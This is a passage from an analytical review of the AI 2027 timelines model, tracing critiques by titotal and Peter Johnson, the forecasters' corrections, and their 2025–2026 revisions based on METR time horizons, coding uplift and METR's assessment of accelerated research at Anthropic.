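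titotal let the computer choose the ceiling too, and the fit had AI already close to its maximum, at a score of about 0.5. titotal did not believe this and meant it to show that the data could not support an extrapolation. Lifland answered that a ceiling of 0.5 is impossible when METR's reference solutions score 1.0, so an informed guess is better than a free fit. He is right that the free fit is useless, but the guess was less harmless than it looked. Lifland and Jurkovic had written that changing the ceiling barely mattered, having tried values from 1.75 to 2.25. Any ceiling below 1.5, the score that counts as saturation, would mean that AI never gets there. The average of METR's own estimates of the highest achievable scores was 1.67, which is outside the range they tested. They have since added the words "within this range".

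A stranger problem was that the simulation did not include the fitted curve. The curve gave an 80% interval from early 2026 to early 2027, but the forecasters entered their own dates. Lifland's interval ended four years after the curve's, and Jurkovic's most likely date was in the second half of 2025, before the curve's interval began.

titotal at first called this a clear-cut falsehood, on the grounds that the write-up never listed the dates actually used. They were in fact in a table in the RE-Bench section, and titotal withdrew the charge and apologised, but maintained that most readers would think the curve had fed the simulation. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed that the text was unclear and added a sentence. They pointed out that forecasters with different dates could not all have been using the curve's output. They also defended adjusting a fit by hand when one has reason to distrust it,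 and Lifland had thought this one far too certain.

The principle is sound, but the only reason the write-up gave for adjusting the curve was that it was probably a little too fast, since early 2025 had brought no new record scores. That would justify later dates, but Jurkovic's were earlier.

The forecasters had to guess the time horizon, doubling time and progress multiplier again for the future date when the benchmark saturates. titotal asked why they did not start from METR's current data. The restart also distorted the growth curves. The median doubling time at saturation was three months, down from 4.5, partly because superexponential growth would have shortened it by then, but the simulation used this shorter time in the exponential runs as well. With Lifland's values, the exponential backcast looked as if progress would stop for almost two years and then resume where it had left off.

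Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that titotal's comparison was slightly mismatched, because method 2 measures horizons against top experts and METR does not. Adjusting for this would raise both curves about fivefold. The superexponential curve would then fit recent AIs better, but the exponential curve would still fit poorly. They accepted that they had handled the shorter doubling time badly, and largely agreed that the RE-Bench step served no purpose. It was left over from a version of the model that predated METR's time horizon paper, and they had been short of time. They dropped it from the next model.

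### Mistakes in the gap estimates

titotal said less about the gaps that follow, partly because no one can check guesses about skills that future AIs will acquire in some future order. But one estimate contradicted the rest of the simulation. For the move to very large codebases, Lifland assumed a doubling time of three months, the same as at RE-Bench saturation, although in superexponential runs it would have fallen by then. titotal counted eight doublings in between and put the later figure at 1.2 months. The stage's median values imply only about five doublings, and so about 1.8 months. Lifland and Kokotajlo conceded that titotal might be right. Correcting it would shorten a three-month gap by about a month, so this mistake had made the forecast slightly too slow.

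Lifland later found a larger error in the gap for cost and speed. He had reasoned about cost and speed instead of the number of copies and their speed. If a speed-up is worth its square in extra copies, because one fast worker is more useful than several slow ones, then 30 times the copies at 30 times the speed is equivalent to 27,000 times as much parallel labour (30 × 30²). The corrected reasoning gives a gap of about 0.7 years using RE-Bench data, or 1.9 years using price trends measured by the research group Epoch AI, compared with his original 6.9 months.

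### Peter Johnson's corrections and the combined effect

The biggest correction came from Peter Johnson. He raised problems with the model before titotal did but, as Lifland said on AXRP, never wrote a big post about them. In an update to Lifland and Jurkovic's write-up, Lifland credits him with suggesting or inspiring every change in the May 2025 version. The table shows how many months each change added to Lifland's median.

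| Change in May 2025 | Method 1 | Method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns to research | +13 | +8 |
| Superexponential growth can begin later | +5 | −1 |
| Uncertainty about the share of progress due to algorithms | +3 | +2 |
| That share raised from 50% to 55% | −1 | −3 |
| New forecast for growth in research staff | 0 | +4 |
| New forecast for growth in computing power | 0 | +2 |
| Uncertainty about how quickly doublings shorten | +1 | +1 |
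| All changes together | +18 | +15 |

Each figure comes from 5,000 simulation runs and could be off by a month or two, so the columns don't add up exactly.

The change in the first row corrects a conceptual mistake. In the April model, an AI that doubled the speed of research on algorithms also doubled the rate at which algorithms improved. That is true at the moment the AI arrives, but faster research also uses up the easy discoveries sooner. Lifland gave an extreme example on AXRP, in which an AI that would speed up today's research a millionfold achieves almost nothing because algorithms are already close to the best possible. In the May version, each doubling of cumulative research effort brings the same amount of progress, so a company has to keep accelerating its research to keep its algorithms improving at the same rate.

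The May version still contained the interpolation error. Johnson's changes had moved the method 1 median from August 2027 to February 2029, and fixing the error moved it another nine months, to November 2029. Together, the changes delayed the median by 27 months and cut the chance of an SC by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland and Kokotajlo attribute a small part of the total delay to improvements they thought of themselves. In June, Lifland had written that titotal's points would not significantly move the overall median, but he later edited this to say that they plausibly would.

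## Is a forecast built on judgement worth using?

Lifland and Kokotajlo could correct the code, but most of the model's inputs were still guesses, and they disagreed with titotal about what people should do with such a forecast.

titotal had warned people not to plan their lives around a model with so little conceptual or empirical support. METR's series had about eleven data points, too few to choose between very different curves. Adding parameters to so little data, titotal argued, makes a forecast look more precise without making it more accurate. titotal's advice was to make plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty.

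Lifland and Kokotajlo replied that people assume some timeline anyway when they make decisions. Someone who starts ten years of training, for instance, is betting that the job will still exist at the end of it. They considered modelling plus intuition better than intuition alone, and publishing a model lets other people correct it, as titotal and Johnson did. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025) adds that trend extrapolation probably has a better record than intuition, though its examples are mixed. Around 2000, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg reasoned from the brain's computing power that human-level AI would come in the late 2020s, but Hans Moravec had used the same approach in 1988 and predicted 2010.

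In the discussion of the critique, Ben West asked which better model people should use. One possible answer is none, and another commenter, JWS, gave examples of models that were worse than having no model. A model can be worse than none if it makes people more confident than their evidence justifies. Whether this one did depends largely on what people took from it, because Lifland's own 80% interval ran from 2026 to after 2050, but the scenario's title gave a single year.

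*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) advises people to prepare for superintelligence in 2027 and to have a fallback in case it takes longer. That is close to titotal's advice. But anyone who follows it must decide how much to prepare for each possibility, which requires at least rough probabilities.

### How the dates moved

The group has revised its forecast five times since April 2025 and has twice changed the milestone it forecasts. From December 2025 it mainly forecast the automated coder (AC), an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is slightly easier to reach than an SC. In November 2026 the group switched to a later milestone, the superhuman AI researcher (SAR), which is roughly an AI so good at research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones.

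| Forecast | Milestone | Median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | SC | Lifland's two methods: 2027 and 2028; his own view: 2030 |
| May 2025 | SC | Lifland's two methods: 2029 and 2030 |
| December 2025 | AC | Lifland's model: late 2030; his own view: mid-2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo: mid-2028; Lifland: mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | AC | Kokotajlo: November 2027; Halstead: January 2029; Lifland: January 2030 |
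| November 2026 | SAR | All the forecasters: 2027 |

Johnson's corrections account for the first change. In December the group replaced both methods with a single model and dropped RE-Bench. The new model still uses METR's time horizons, but to estimate how much effective compute an AC would need. It then simulates how quickly a company reaches that amount, allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff and for AI's help with research. After the AC, it tracks "research taste", meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from them, until AI matches the best human researcher and becomes an SAR.

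This model put full coding automation three to five years later than the old one. AI Futures Project attributed most of the change to better modelling of how AI speeds up research, and said its views had changed more because of modelling than because of new evidence. That supports titotal's charge of fragility, because largely the same people arrived at a very different date by describing the process differently. AI Futures Project also acknowledged that many of the new parameters were "intuitive guesses". Kokotajlo had a strong intuition that an AC was no more than five years away, but mostly went with the model.

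At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an AC was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) brought both forward by about a year and a half, partly because of measurements. METR had enlarged its task suite, and new AIs had continued the fast growth seen since 2024, so Kokotajlo cut his doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5.

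But Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an AC would need from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If horizons double every four months, that change alone brings the date forward by about six months. METR's data on how fast horizons are growing cannot show how long a horizon an AC needs.

### Coding uplift instead of time horizons

By August the forecasters had become less confident in time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, wrote that the method had "huge weaknesses". They said it was unclear which time horizon an AC would need, or whether any finite one would be enough, and that strong disagreements about superexponential growth led to vastly different dates. titotal had raised both points in June 2025.

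They now preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the part due to AI is uplift minus 1, and the simple version of the method assumes that this part grows exponentially:

u(t) = 1 + (u₀ − 1) · 2^(t/d)

Here u₀ is today's uplift, t is the number of months from now, and d is the doubling time of uplift minus 1. Lifland had repaired the progress multiplier in the same way. Kokotajlo put today's uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an AC at 20. Uplift minus 1 must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That is about 21 months, so the AC arrives in May 2028.

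Changing one input at a time shows which guesses matter:

| Input changed | Months to AC |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Uplift today is 1.2 | 33 |
| Uplift today is 4 | 13 |
| Doubling time is 3.5 months | 15 |
| An AC needs an uplift of 32 | 25 |

The requirement matters less than it did for exponential time horizons, where Lifland's and Jurkovic's targets were 28 months apart. The other two inputs are hard to measure. For today's uplift, Lifland and colleagues cite a METR study that found 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. They also cite an Anthropic staff survey from April 2026 with an average of 4. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 is a judgement between these figures.

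The doubling time comes mostly from Anthropic's surveys, in which uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Taken literally, that means doubling every two months. The forecasters lengthened this to 3.5 months because the later survey concerned Mythos Preview, a model well above Anthropic's usual trend. Kokotajlo chose 5 months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. They reasoned that if staff exaggerate by a constant amount, the growth rate is still about right. But the two surveys are not very comparable, because the first figure is a median among heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool and the second is a geometric mean.

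METR (2026) had already objected to an earlier Anthropic staff survey, citing its small sample, its wording and the difficulty of getting accurate answers to such questions. METR's own survey (METR, 2026) points to slower growth. Its respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. The survey asked about value rather than speed, but by the same formula, the gain from AI doubled about every seven months over the past year and would take about twenty months to double again at the rate respondents expected.

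Kokotajlo's final median was six months earlier than the simple formula gives, probably in part because in the full model the doubling time can shorten as AI automates more work. He was encouraged that three methods, based on time horizons, uplift and AI companies' revenue, gave him nearly the same date. He chose the parameters for all three, however, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. AI Futures Project conceded that its forecasters might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters. Lifland, however, looked at the simple uplift model's results before setting his uplift parameters.

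### Grading the scenario

The forecasters also compared AI 2027's dated predictions with events. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that progress on quantitative measures was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. They had predicted that AI would score 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repairs, by mid-2025, but the best AI reached 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. METR's time horizons were almost exactly on pace for a typical model run matching the scenario, but at only 66% of the pace shown in the faulty graph on the website.

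Averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have put progress at 75% of the scenario's pace. By August, AI Futures Project put the figure at 70 to 90%, and calculated that an automated coder (AC) would arrive in mid-2027 if progress continued at 75%. Its estimate of research uplift was much further behind the scenario than the other measures were, partly because the forecasters had since lowered their estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began.

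This is a respectable record for a scenario whose authors thought its timeline was somewhat early. It is weaker evidence for the simulation, because revenue and benchmark scores can rise on schedule even if the growth curve is wrong.

### METR's assessment and the move to 2027

The biggest revision followed METR's assessment of research at Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the estimate rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines scores on many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

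When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of it. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. METR added that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

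Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, concluded that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times as fast as its historical rate. That put reality five months ahead of AI 2027 on this measure. In August, the chance of such a speed-up by November had been less than 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the fastest of the three.

All the forecasters now thought an SAR likely in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development. They also gave a 35 to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually every task would arrive before 2028. They warned that they had written the post quickly and that it might contain modelling errors. Several methods gave broadly similar dates for an SAR:

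| Method | SAR |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much research it has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift per ECI point | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the simulation runs with a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

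The last method, discarding the runs that do not match new data, is the most awkward. It is the correct way to learn from the data if the simulation is right. But when so few runs match, the simulation may be wrong, and the forecast then comes from a handful of extreme parameter values. Lifland and colleagues accepted that the model had failed here and looked for reasons, without reaching strong conclusions. They also found that adding the requirement of a 1.2 speed-up in May 2026 made the forecast date later.

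The overall acceleration used as the input is also uncertain. If it is really 1.4 and AI still accounts for 80% of the speedup, AI is speeding up progress by a factor of only 1.3. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's graph and found that a one-off jump with Anthropic's Mythos models, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fitted well.

In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) first endorsed METR's findings, then changed his mind. METR ruled out training compute as the cause, but not the compute researchers use for experiments. In a model by Ryan Greenblatt, doubling experiment compute relative to its trend would speed up progress by a factor of 1.24 with no extra help from AI. Tadepalli thinks Anthropic has very probably increased its experiment compute, because experiments are worth more when researchers are more productive.

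Tadepalli also doubts staff reports of how much AI speeds up their work. In informal polls, Anthropic staff said that AI made them up to 12 times faster. He calculates that even a sevenfold speedup would mean the company would rather fire 98% of its researchers than give up its best AI. OpenAI asked its researchers a similar question, and the median answer was that they would give up 40% of headcount to keep frontier AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. Tadepalli calculates that this answer corresponds to people working about 1.3 times faster and overall progress being only 1.10 to 1.12 times faster. The comparison leaves out whatever help GPT-5.2 already gave, so the total speedup from AI should be higher, as he expects.

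Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Extrapolating from ECI scores gives an 80% time horizon of 26.7 hours for the best AI in September 2026. Naam's estimate from OpenAI's real work is 133 times shorter, or about 12 minutes. Lifland had set his original requirement at ten years partly to allow for a gap between tidy tests and messy work, so the gap does not refute the forecasts by itself. In Naam's analysis, the horizon at OpenAI also grew much more slowly from June to October than the forecasts imply, which matters more. The data do not cover Anthropic, which has not published comparable data.

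Four days before the new forecast came out, Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that simply extrapolating METR's result leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. Mowshowitz thought the forecast went a little too far and put the chance of an SAR in 2027 somewhat below 50%. But he also asked why people had needed METR's report to believe what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying.

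### Responsive or fragile?

In May and December 2025, the forecasters moved to later dates, mainly because they had repaired or rebuilt the model. In 2026 they moved to earlier dates, mainly because of evidence that AI was improving faster than they had expected. If an SAR arrives in 2027, the original model's early dates will look good, but they depended on mistakes that its authors have since corrected.

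A large change to a forecast is reasonable after a result the forecaster thought less than 4% likely. In August, Lifland's median for an AC was January 2030, and three months later he thought a harder milestone was likely by the end of 2027. But the result that changed his mind most combined an estimate that could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 with a guess about AI's share. Such uncertain evidence would normally justify a smaller change, though Lifland and colleagues say many other factors also influenced them.

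The early end of the forecasts has changed less than the medians. In December 2025, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an AC by about mid-2027, and his median was mid-2032. By August 2026 his median had moved to January 2030, but he still gave a 10% chance by about mid-2027. Someone deciding whether to prepare for full coding automation in 2027 would have reached much the same conclusion from either forecast, but the choice between a two-year project and a five-year one would have depended on which forecast they used.
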